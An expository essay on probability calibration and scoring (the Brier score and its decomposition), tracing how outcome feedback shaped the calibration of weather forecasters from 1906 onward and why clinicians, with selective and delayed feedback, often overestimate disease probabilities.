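# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments: When Outcome Feedback Produces Calibrated Experts

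## What calibration is and how it is scored

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the statements turn out to be true. About 70% of the statements to which a well-calibrated judge assigns a 70% probability come true. Calibration varies widely across the occupations researchers have studied. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed studies going back to 1906 and found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated. In most other tasks, people claimed more certainty than their answers justified, including experienced clinical psychologists. Later research found that expert bridge players were also well calibrated. Onkal and Muradoglu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, cite earlier work in which probability forecasts of share prices were quite inaccurate. Clinicians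 can have as many years of practice as weather forecasters, so length of experience cannot fully explain these differences, and the explanation usually proposed is feedback.

A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. If a judge puts the chance of rain at 70% and the day stays dry, the judge had allowed a 30% chance of that. But in an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, a judge gives 70% to each of 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true, so the judge's probabilities were clearly wrong. Calibration is therefore a property of many judgments taken together. A judge is overconfident when fewer statements come true than the assigned probabilities imply, and underconfident when more do. For statements given a probability of 80%, a judge who is right 70% of the time is overconfident, and one who is right 95% of the time is underconfident.

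A good record requires more than calibration. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is calibrated, since about half are boys, but has told the parents nothing. The doctor lacks resolution, also called discrimination, which is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that come true and cases that do not.

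### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram, displays such a record. To draw one, a researcher collects many probability statements, finds out which were true, and groups them by stated probability (60% to 69%, for example). The researcher then plots the proportion of true statements in each group against the group's average stated probability. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. A point at 80 across and 60 up means that statements given a probability of about 80% were true 60% of the time.

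Overconfidence appears differently on a calibration curve depending on the question format. In the half-range format, the judge picks one of two answers (absinthe is a precious stone, or a liqueur) and states the chance, from 50% to 100%, that the choice is correct. An overconfident judge's points fall below the diagonal. In the full-range format, the judge states the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a fixed proposition is true, such as that it will rain tomorrow. An overconfident judge states chances that are too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it. A full-range curve that lies entirely below the diagonal is a sign that the judge habitually overestimates the chance of rain, which is a different fault.

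Calibration curves can mislead when they are based on few cases. In *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, Wilks (2000) prints a bar chart beside each curve showing how often the forecasters used each probability, and omits any point based on fewer than ten forecasts. The choice of questions also matters, because even people with a fair idea of their own ignorance will look overconfident on a short quiz with a few misleading questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

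Stone and Opel also report a statistical objection that is harder to dismiss. Suppose a judge's sense of certainty is right on average, but the number the judge writes down varies randomly around it. Many statements the judge felt only 85% or 90% sure of will then be recorded at 95%, so fewer than 95% of the statements at that level will come true. This random error flattens the calibration curve, which looks like overconfidence even if the judge has no general tendency to exaggerate.

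### The Brier score and why it is proper

The standard measure of a whole record comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to remove a nuisance: forecasters who knew how the bureau would mark them could gain by "playing the system", and so might forecast something other than what they expected. His remedy was to average the squared errors. In the modern form, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out,

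Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Brier added up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern value. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale), while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale).

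A scoring rule is proper if a judge gets the best expected score by stating the probability he or she believes. Let the judge believe that the chance is q, and state p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The judge cannot change the second term, q(1 − q). The first term is never negative and is zero only when p = q, so the judge gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. Reporting a number above or below q worsens the expected score by the square of the difference.

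Many sensible-looking scoring formulas reward judges for misstating their beliefs. One is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A judge who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so anyone paid by that formula would soon learn to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so the judge does better by saying 70%.

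### Splitting the score

A Brier score on its own gives no hint of why a judge did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Group the forecasts by the value stated. Write pₖ for the value in group k, nₖ for the number of forecasts in the group, oₖ for the fraction of them that came true, and b for the fraction that came true overall, the base rate. Then

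reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

The reliability term is confusingly named, because it measures miscalibration and its best value is zero. Because the errors are squared, it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. To find the direction, researchers subtract the proportion of correct answers from the average stated confidence. Every proper score can be split in a similar way, not just those based on squared errors, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

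In one example, 30 of 100 days are wet. One forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 50 days, 5 of which are wet, and a 50% chance on the other 50, 25 of which are wet. Both forecasts match the observed frequencies, so reliability is 0. The two groups lie 0.2 below and 0.2 above the base rate of 0.3, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17. A second forecaster who says 30% every day is equally well calibrated but scores 0.21. A third forecaster sorts the days into the same two groups as the first but says 0% and 80%.

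| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0% or 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Skill and calibration are separate. The third forecaster knows as much about the weather as the first, but scores worse than the colleague who knows only how often it rains.

Reliability and resolution also differ in how easily someone else can supply them. Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the amount a judge's score would improve if each stated value were replaced with the frequency observed for it. Changing the third forecaster's 0% to 10% and 80% to 50% lowers the score from 0.22 to 0.17. Zhu and Ebert, who work on forecast verification at American and Australian weather centres, conclude that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but can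 never improve resolution. Relabelling the 50% group, for example, cannot separate its wet days from its dry ones. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives the extreme example of a market analyst who states even multiples of 10% (0%, 20%) whenever the Dow Jones average is about to rise and odd multiples whenever it is not. The numbers are nonsense as probabilities, but their resolution is perfect, and a client who broke the code could get rich. Yates thought that psychologists were dwelling on calibration at the expense of more important qualities.

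Real forecasts can also be poorly calibrated yet still distinguish more likely outcomes from less likely ones. Wilks examined the US Climate Prediction Center's long-range outlooks, which gave probabilities that a coming month or season would be unusually cool, warm, dry or wet. The years 1995 to 1998 were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 baseline. The forecasters had not allowed for this, so their probabilities were far from the observed frequencies and their overall skill score was very low. Yet at every lead time, warm periods occurred more often when the forecasters had given them a higher probability. Correcting for the shift in climate would have recovered much of the forecasts' value.

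The uncertainty term can make comparisons of Brier scores between fields misleading. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, one with a Brier score of 0.13 and the other with a worse score of 0.23. The disease was present in 10% of the first one's patients and 45% of the second's, so uncertainty is 0.09 for the first and about 0.25 for the second. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than they would have by quoting the base rate to every patient, and the second did slightly better.

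Resolution is also harder to interpret when the event is the judge's own success. Suppose a doctor gives some unborn children a 75% chance of being a boy and others 25%, and these probabilities are accurate. The doctor can tell the cases apart quite well. But if the doctor instead guesses each child's sex and gives the chance that the guess is correct, that chance is always 75%, so resolution is zero. In a self-assessment, resolution measures how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and a person who knows a subject well may still do this poorly.

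### Kinds of feedback and kinds of environment

Three kinds of feedback might help a judge improve. For a doctor who estimates the chance of pneumonia, outcome feedback is what happened in each case, such as an X-ray showing that the patient had the disease. Performance feedback summarizes the doctor's record, for instance in a table showing that half of the patients given an 80% chance had pneumonia. Environmental feedback is information about the task itself, such as the fact that high fever is associated with pneumonia. Performance feedback can take several forms, and Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* compared separate reports on calibration and on resolution with outcome feedback alone.

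Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and resolution depend on different abilities. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 undergraduates who knew little about art history, and asked them for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Some students then saw their own calibration graphs and got a few minutes of advice. Others heard a half-hour lecture on the styles of the periods, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

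On the hard slides, overconfidence fell from 19 percentage points to 11 among the students who had seen their graphs, but their resolution did not improve. The lecture raised the share of correct answers from 57% to 71% and resolution from 0.054 to 0.092, but left overconfidence about the same. On the easy slides, overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11 among the students who had heard the lecture, because they overestimated how much art history they had learned.

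The experiment's result for resolution is clearer than its result for reliability, at least on the hard slides. The reliability term fell among the students who saw their graphs, but the change did not differ significantly from the control group's. Those students also finished 2 points underconfident on the easy slides. The experimenters had advised them to be wary of extreme values, and a general habit of lowering their confidence ratings would explain much of their improvement.

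Outcome feedback also matters in theory. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a judge with mutually consistent probabilities who gets no outcome feedback and regards the events as interchangeable should expect to be calibrated only if the judge also regards them as independent. Suppose a judge thinks a bent coin is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or 50% of the time. Without seeing any tosses, the judge should say 70% for each one. The actual frequency will settle near 90% or near 50%, so the judge will be miscalibrated either way, despite reasoning correctly. If the judge can watch the tosses, the stated probability will move towards the right value. A clinician who never hears how patients fared is in the same position as the judge who cannot see the tosses.

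Whether people get reliable feedback on outcomes depends on the setting, which Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) classify as kind or wicked in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. In a kind environment, the learner's experience is representative of the cases they will judge later, and feedback is accurate and plentiful. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing, misleading or systematically unlike those later cases. Hogarth and colleagues argue that a kind environment is necessary for accurate intuitive judgment, but they do not claim it is sufficient. They attribute any errors that remain in a kind environment to the person. The forecaster who said 0% and 80% could have made that mistake even in a kind environment, with a rain gauge to check every morning.

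## Weather forecasters and daily verification, 1906 to today

Weather forecasters recorded their confidence and checked the results decades before psychologists began to study calibration. In 1906 W. E. Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, published a scheme in which he marked each forecast with a number to show how confident he was in it. A 5 meant he was nearly certain, a 4 meant he expected to be right about 90% of the time, and a 3 meant about 60%. The forecasts he marked 5 were right more than 98% of the time, those marked 4 about 94%, and those marked 3 about 79%. Cooke could tell his better forecasts from his worse ones, but he was underconfident, especially about those he marked 3.

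In 1920 the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck published a trial of rain forecasts expressed as percentages. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for correcting the probabilities of machine-learning systems, reproduces his table of 123 forecasts. Most of his probabilities were slightly too low. For example, it rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time. Two fewer wet days would have lowered that figure to 40%, so the table shows only that his probabilities were roughly right.

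### The rain probabilities of 1965

Regular public forecasts with probabilities began in 1955, when the Travelers Weather Service issued them in Hartford, Connecticut. Government forecasters followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. In 1965 the government service, now called the National Weather Service, extended rain probabilities to the whole country. Murphy and Winkler (1973) explain in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that probabilities let forecasters express their uncertainty and gave the public a basis for decisions. Some forecasters and members of the public resisted at first, but within a decade both groups had come to value the probabilities.

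The programme tied each probability to an event that anyone could check. "Precipitation" meant at least 0.01 inch of water in a stated period, and one official rain gauge determined whether it had occurred. The published probability was the average across all points in the forecast area, and forecasters usually assumed that it was the same at every point.

*Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports the results of a 1972 questionnaire that drew 689 replies from the service's forecasters. Only 40% of respondents preferred the official definition of the probability of rain. Another 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and 15% preferred the share of the area that rain would cover. About half let their impressions of how the public understood the probabilities affect their forecasts. Some of these forecasters moved their probabilities towards a plain yes or no,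 and others towards the usual frequency of rain. The forecasters' good calibration did not come from a firm grasp of the theory, and Murphy and Winkler recommended that the service train them in probability and statistics.

### St. Louis and Denver

*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports an experiment with fourteen government forecasters in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73. At about 4 a.m. and 4 p.m., the forecaster on duty gave probabilities for the next three twelve-hour periods. These included the chance of rain at each of five gauges, the average chance across a network of twenty gauges, and the chance of rain at one or more of the twenty. In 257 shifts, the forecasters produced 771 sets of probabilities.

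The average gauge recorded rain in 22.7% of the periods, and the forecasters' average probability was within 0.2 percentage points of that. The official gauge had recorded rain in only 18.4% of such periods in the same months of 1950 to 1964, so the forecasters had not simply quoted the usual frequency.

Averages can agree even when the individual probabilities are wrong, so the calibration curve is a better test. The curve ran close to the diagonal, but forecasters set low probabilities slightly too high and high ones slightly too low, a mild form of Cooke's underconfidence. Earlier studies of weather forecasts had found the same tendency. The 771 sets covered only 265 separate periods, and five forecasters produced 83% of the sets, so the effective sample is smaller than 771.

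The same forecasters did much worse on the chance of rain somewhere in the area. They gave an average chance of 24.0%, but it rained 33.2% of the time. Their probabilities were also sometimes inconsistent. Rain at any gauge counts as rain in the area, so the chance for the area cannot be lower than the highest chance for a single gauge. The forecasters made it lower on 59 occasions and equal on 689. Equal chances make sense only if that gauge gets rain whenever it rains anywhere in the area.

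This comparison is unusually informative because the same forecasters made both kinds of forecast on the same days. They had long practice forecasting rain at a point and learned each result from the official gauge, but they did not routinely forecast rain somewhere in the area. Even Murphy and Winkler had to wait for the gauge network's readings, so the forecasters probably did not learn the area results day by day. The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the forecasters also lacked practice with area forecasts and may have misunderstood how the area event related to the point event. It does suggest that their calibration was specific to the task. Meteorologists are also no better calibrated than other people on general-knowledge questions.

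A second experiment, in Denver, suggests that calibration can carry over to a closely related task. Murphy and Winkler (1973) asked four experienced forecasters to express their uncertainty about the day's high and low temperatures in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*. Two gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the temperature. They found each range by choosing a temperature that they thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below, then dividing each side in the same way. The other two stated the chance that the temperature would fall within a range 5°F or 9°F wide.

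The first pair produced 132 forecasts. The temperature fell inside the 50% range 45% of the time and inside the 75% range 73% of the time, differences that could easily be due to chance. The Weather Service published its temperature forecasts without probabilities, so these forecasters had no record of past temperature probabilities to learn from. But they could see every day how far their temperature forecasts had missed, and they were used to stating probabilities for rain. Feedback on the size of errors may therefore be enough to calibrate someone who already knows how to express uncertainty in numbers. This is a lot to infer from two people, who had also received long instructions and encouragement to practise.

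Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) reviewed American operational and experimental programmes and concluded that forecasters could state both kinds of probability reliably. Their later review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), described the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail. Weather forecasters' reputation for calibration therefore rests on far more evidence than psychologists had for most other professions. Few other experts wrote down probabilities that a researcher could check, so they may have been better calibrated than anyone knew.

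### The Zierikzee experiment

The experiment at Zierikzee, in the Netherlands, came closer to testing the effect of feedback. From October 1980, forecasters there gave probabilities for wind speed, visibility and precipitation events in six-hour periods. In the first year their probabilities were generally too high. Murphy and the Dutch meteorologist Harald Daan then showed the forecasters how they had performed, individually and as a group. In the second year their probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies and their forecasts were more skilful.

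The forecasters could already see the weather throughout the first year. Between that year and the next, they received performance feedback, which suited the kind of error they were making. A forecaster who learns that events given a 40% chance happened only 25% of the time can start saying 25%, but this is hard to learn from single outcomes.

The design cannot show that the feedback caused the improvement, because every forecaster received it and there was no control group. By the second year, the forecasters also had a year's practice at stating probabilities. Murphy and Daan acknowledged both influences in their title, *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, and Murphy (1985) published a short note on the work under the same title. Onkal and Muradoglu later cited the experiment, along with another field study from 1985, as evidence that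 calibration feedback works for weather forecasters, but the experiment's comparison of two years is not enough to establish that.

The weather could also have changed. Suppose forecasters give an event an average chance of 30% in both years, and it happens 20% of the time in the first year and 28% in the second. The gap between their average forecast and the actual frequency falls from 10 percentage points to 2, although they have learned nothing. Comparing many kinds of event reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a stormy year can bring more high winds, rain and poor visibility together.

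Researchers could have separated the effect of feedback from that of experience by giving the summary to half the forecasters, chosen at random, and to the rest a year later. They could also have checked when the forecasts improved, since practice should produce gradual improvement during the first year, whereas a summary handed over on one date should produce a sudden change. Laboratory researchers have since compared groups given different kinds of feedback, but most of the participants were students.

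### What else forecasters had

American forecasters had several advantages besides learning outcomes promptly. They forecast a precisely defined event, the weather service scored their forecasts, computers supplied statistical predictions, and they repeated the same task many times. Because these advantages usually came together, the record offers some clues about how much each one contributed but is not enough to separate their effects.

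A precise definition of the forecast event seems to have mattered more for how forecasts were checked than for what forecasters thought. In the 1972 survey, most forecasters preferred a different event from the official one. Yet the St. Louis forecasters' probabilities matched the frequency of rain at a point, which is what the official gauge recorded. A forecaster who thinks of rain anywhere in the city, but whose record depends on one gauge, has reason to adjust their probabilities until they fit that gauge.

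Scoring gave forecasters feedback on their performance, in addition to the outcomes themselves. By 1967 Lawrence Hughes of the Weather Bureau had written a memorandum, which Murphy and Winkler cite, on using a printout of verification results to improve rain probability forecasts in the bureau's Central Region, which included St. Louis. The calibration of American forecasters is therefore weak evidence that outcomes alone are enough to produce calibration. Nine years after the national programme began, Murphy and Winkler listed forecasters' use of feedback among the subjects that still needed experiments.

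By the early 1970s the Weather Service was routinely sending its forecasters computer guidance, which included probabilities calculated by statistical methods, so a forecaster could have looked well calibrated by copying them. Murphy and Winkler tested how such guidance affected forecasters' own rain probabilities in an experiment in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle. But guidance cannot have been essential to good calibration, because Cooke and Hallenbeck produced roughly accurate probabilities long before it existed.

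Repetition is the hardest advantage to separate from feedback, because each new forecast brought another outcome. Forecasters also repeated the same task less regularly than "daily forecasting" suggests. In Denver, they rotated between public forecasts, aviation and other duties, and each needed more than six months to complete about thirty sets of temperature forecasts. Over a career, they still made a great many forecasts, and the outcome of each came within a day or two.

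### The Weather Channel's distorted probabilities

Forecasts can be poorly calibrated even when the outcomes are known quickly. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 rain probabilities with gauge records at 42 places. The probabilities were collected between November 2004 and January 2006 from the website of The Weather Channel, an American commercial broadcaster. When the website gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day probabilities from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

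Bickel and Kim attribute the distortion partly to the software. The Weather Channel's forecasters set the probabilities only indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". An algorithm then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the algorithm seems to have treated all low probabilities as nearly equivalent.

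The excess is more striking because the company's definition should have made the published numbers too low. The website showed the highest probability for any single hour of the daytime forecast period, and the chance of rain at some point in the period must be at least that high.

The forecasts nevertheless contained useful information. Forecasts of 20% made up 28% of the same-day total, and their miscalibration added about 0.006 to a Brier score of 0.095. The Weather Channel's same-day skill score, the percentage by which its Brier score improved on the score from always stating the base rate, was 36%. In 1977 Murphy and Winkler found a skill score of about 31% for a sample of National Weather Service forecasts, but their sample included longer-range forecasts, which are harder.

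| Days ahead | Average stated chance | Frequency of rain | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | −12.0% |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | −8.2% |

Forecasts can stay calibrated even as skill falls at longer range. A forecaster who knows little about the weather nine days from now can stay calibrated by keeping close to the base rate. The Weather Channel's computer forecasts did not keep close to it. Of 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 gave a 60% chance of rain and only 95 gave 50%. Human forecasters rarely changed the computer forecasts beyond six days, so these figures show how poor statistical guidance can be. At shorter range, the forecasters seem to have added considerable skill but also to have introduced the errors in the low probabilities.

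The Weather Channel's forecasters could check whether it had rained as easily as government forecasters could. But a forecaster who noticed that days given a 20% chance of rain were nearly always dry could not simply enter 5% the next time. Feedback can improve a stated probability only if someone uses it to change the number or the procedure that produces it.

### Rare and dangerous weather

Forecasters have much less to learn from when events are rare. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts had been correct. His figures cover 2,803 forecasts, and a tornado occurred in 51 of those cases. He was right 96.6% of the time, but he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always predicted no tornado. A tornado occurred on 28 of the 100 occasions when he predicted one.

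Probabilities make such forecasts more informative, but forecasters still have few tornadoes to check them against. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance on each of 100 days when the true chance is 4%. Nearly a quarter of the time, two or fewer tornadoes would occur, and the record would not reveal the error. The same proportional error is much easier to spot in common events. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days when the true chance is 40%, it will almost certainly rain on far more than 20 of them.

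Forecasters may also state higher probabilities than they believe for fear of missing a dangerous event, which can do more harm than an unnecessary warning. Joslyn (2007) notes that experienced forecasters generally give reliable probabilities, but cites evidence that they overforecast when safety is at issue. More feedback on the weather would not remove this fear. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but a forecaster will respond to that incentive only if he or she cares more about the score than about missing a storm.

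### Models trained on a scoring rule

Some recent weather models are trained directly on a proper scoring rule. In July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running AIFS ENS, a machine-learned model, as part of its regular service. It produces an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same period. If 15 of 50 forecasts show rain at a place, the forecast chance of rain there is 30%.

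ECMWF's researchers trained the model with a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. In effect, it adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold: the chance that the temperature will be below 10°C, below 11°C, and so on. For an ensemble, the basic formula is

score = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

where y is what happened, and x and x′ are any two forecasts from the ensemble. Lower is better. The first term penalizes forecasts that are far from the outcome. The second gives credit for differences between the forecasts, so the model gains nothing on average by making them agree more closely than its knowledge justifies. ECMWF reported that the new ensemble was up to 20% better than its physics-based one on some measures.

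Training of this kind provides a precise target and a score for every forecast, with decades of past weather to learn from. But the score treats each place separately, so it does not directly reward a correct probability of rain somewhere in an area, the event that the St. Louis forecasters misjudged. Google DeepMind trained its FGN model (2025) on the same kind of score, and the model still learned realistic weather patterns across whole regions. It produces different forecasts by applying a small set of random numbers to the entire map, so the weather in neighbouring places has to vary together.

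## Physicians and clinical psychologists, 1954 onwards

Clinicians, like weather forecasters, make thousands of predictions over a career. The best-known critique of their judgment, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. It did not examine the experts' probabilities. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well in every study, although the experts always had the same data and sometimes had more. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from interviews and test results. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well for women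 and better for men.

Grove later collected 136 studies from medicine, psychology and related fields that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference.

These results concern accuracy, not calibration. Most of the studies counted correct predictions or measured the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A count of correct predictions leaves out how sure the clinician was, and a correlation stays the same if the clinician halves every number. A clinician who loses to a formula may therefore still be well calibrated if he or she admits to being unsure, and beating the formula doesn't rule out serious overconfidence.

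The formulas succeeded partly because they were consistent. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. A statistical model of each clinician's judgments was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because the model applied the clinician's own habits consistently while the clinician varied from case to case. This random variation also flattens a calibration curve. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, adds that such comparisons suit formulas because the comparisons involve a few possible outcomes and count only average performance.

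### The pneumonia clinic

Measuring clinicians' calibration requires the probabilities they give to particular patients and a way to find out which patients had the disease. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's 1981 study, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, had both. Physicians at an outpatient clinic examined patients who might have pneumonia and stated the probability that each one had it. The researchers used chest X-rays to determine which patients did.

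The physicians greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia. Only 20% of the patients to whom they gave a 90% chance of pneumonia had it, according to a review by Dawson (1995), in *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*. A forecast of 90% for such a group gives a Brier score of 0.65, while a forecast of 20% would have given 0.16.

Yet the physicians handled the evidence sensibly. They recognized that some symptoms, whether present or absent, predict pneumonia better than others, and they appeared to account properly for how common the disease was. In Christensen-Szalanski, Diehr and colleagues' *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* (1982), experienced clinicians accurately judged the relative frequency of three diagnoses among outpatients with coughs. Physicians were also more likely to order an X-ray for patients they thought had a higher probability of pneumonia.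 However, a later paper on patients with coughs, *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, found that clinicians made poor use of normal findings that should have counted against a diagnosis.

A physician can therefore know roughly how common pneumonia is, and which patients are more likely to have it, yet assign each patient the wrong probability. This may be because doctors rarely practise stating numerical probabilities, as the psychologist Gideon Keren proposed.

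Other doctors have made the same error. In a study of adults with sore throats that Dawson reviews, experienced physicians' estimates of the chance of a streptococcal infection averaged 62%, but only 8% of the patients had one. The physicians were modestly able to distinguish patients with the infection from those without it, with an ROC area of 0.67. The ROC area is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the infection gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

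Recent surveys have found overestimates too, though they used imaginary patients. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), 414 family physicians in Istanbul read short case descriptions. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 10%, but the published evidence implied 0.2%. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), doctors and nurse practitioners in primary care overestimated the chance of disease before and after they learned a test result. These surveys mostly test whether clinicians know published disease rates, so they are weaker evidence on calibration than the 1981 study, which followed real patients.

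### What clinicians find out

In ordinary practice, the physicians at the pneumonia clinic did not X-ray everyone with a cough, so their feedback was selective. In *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski found that the physicians missed some patients with pneumonia because they did not request an X-ray. The physicians favoured the signs that went with pneumonia among the patients they X-rayed, which predicted the disease less well than the signs that went with it among all the patients.

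Selective feedback can also make a disease look more common than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with coughs have pneumonia, and a doctor X-rays the 20 most suspicious cases and finds 8 of the 10. The disease appears in 40% of the X-rays, and a doctor who applies that figure to every patient with a cough will overestimate the risk fourfold.

But selective feedback does not easily explain the gap between 90% and 20%. Physicians ordered X-rays most often for the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia, so they should have seen many clear X-rays from patients they had been nearly certain had it. They had much of the information they needed to correct their highest probabilities, but they probably lacked a record that listed each probability next to its result, like the verification tables of the American weather service.

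Many diagnoses are never clearly confirmed or refuted. In *Community-acquired pneumonia*, a study of family doctors in northern Israel, the doctors referred 60% of the patients they diagnosed with pneumonia for an X-ray, and 78% of those patients went, so fewer than half of the diagnoses were checked by X-ray. An X-ray is also a less decisive check than a rain gauge. In *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia*, two radiologists agreed on 85% of the X-rays they both read, but mostly because they agreed about the healthy patients. Their agreement on positive cases was only 60%.

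Clinicians also miss outcomes because patients leave their care. An ambulance crew hands a patient over at the hospital and may never learn the diagnosis. In a German survey, *The urgent need for patients’ diagnoses and outcome feedback* (2025), 47% of emergency staff often or very often wondered what the final diagnosis had been, and 95% would look it up if they had an official way to do so. A family doctor whose patient does not come back cannot tell whether the patient recovered, went to another doctor or died, yet clinicians often take silence as a sign that they were right.

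Delay causes similar trouble. A doctor who prescribes a cholesterol-lowering drug because of a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease will learn little from that patient for years. If the patient stays healthy, the drug may have worked or the patient may never have been in danger. Treatment hides the answer in quicker cases as well. A patient who takes antibiotics for suspected pneumonia and recovers might have had a cold. (The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had set out a formal model of such selection and treatment effects in 1978.)

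Colleagues can give feedback when patients do not, but their feedback depends partly on luck. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors assessed diagnostic reasoning in six ambiguous cases. Their scores depended on whether the case ended well or badly, and they wrote more feedback after a bad outcome. A trainee who gives a serious disease a 10% chance may have judged well even if the patient turns out to have it, but a supervisor who knows the outcome may find that hard to accept.

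### The cost of missing a disease

Doctors may also overstate the chance of a disease because missing it is worse than raising a false alarm, much as some weather forecasters do with dangerous storms. Dawson calls this value-induced bias and cites two researchers who found it in medical settings. If this bias were the main cause of the overestimates, better feedback would do little to reduce them.

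A doctor can allow for the harm of missing a disease without inflating its probability. Suppose missing pneumonia is nine times as harmful as treating a healthy person. At a 10% chance of pneumonia, the expected harm of not treating (0.1 × 9) equals the expected harm of treating (0.9 × 1), so the doctor should treat whenever the chance is above 10%. A doctor who also raises a 10% chance to 50% has counted the harm of a missed case twice. Most of the physicians whom Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues studied seemed to act on such thresholds, though the thresholds varied widely between physicians. They therefore had a way to be cautious without inflating their probabilities, but they may still have inflated them.

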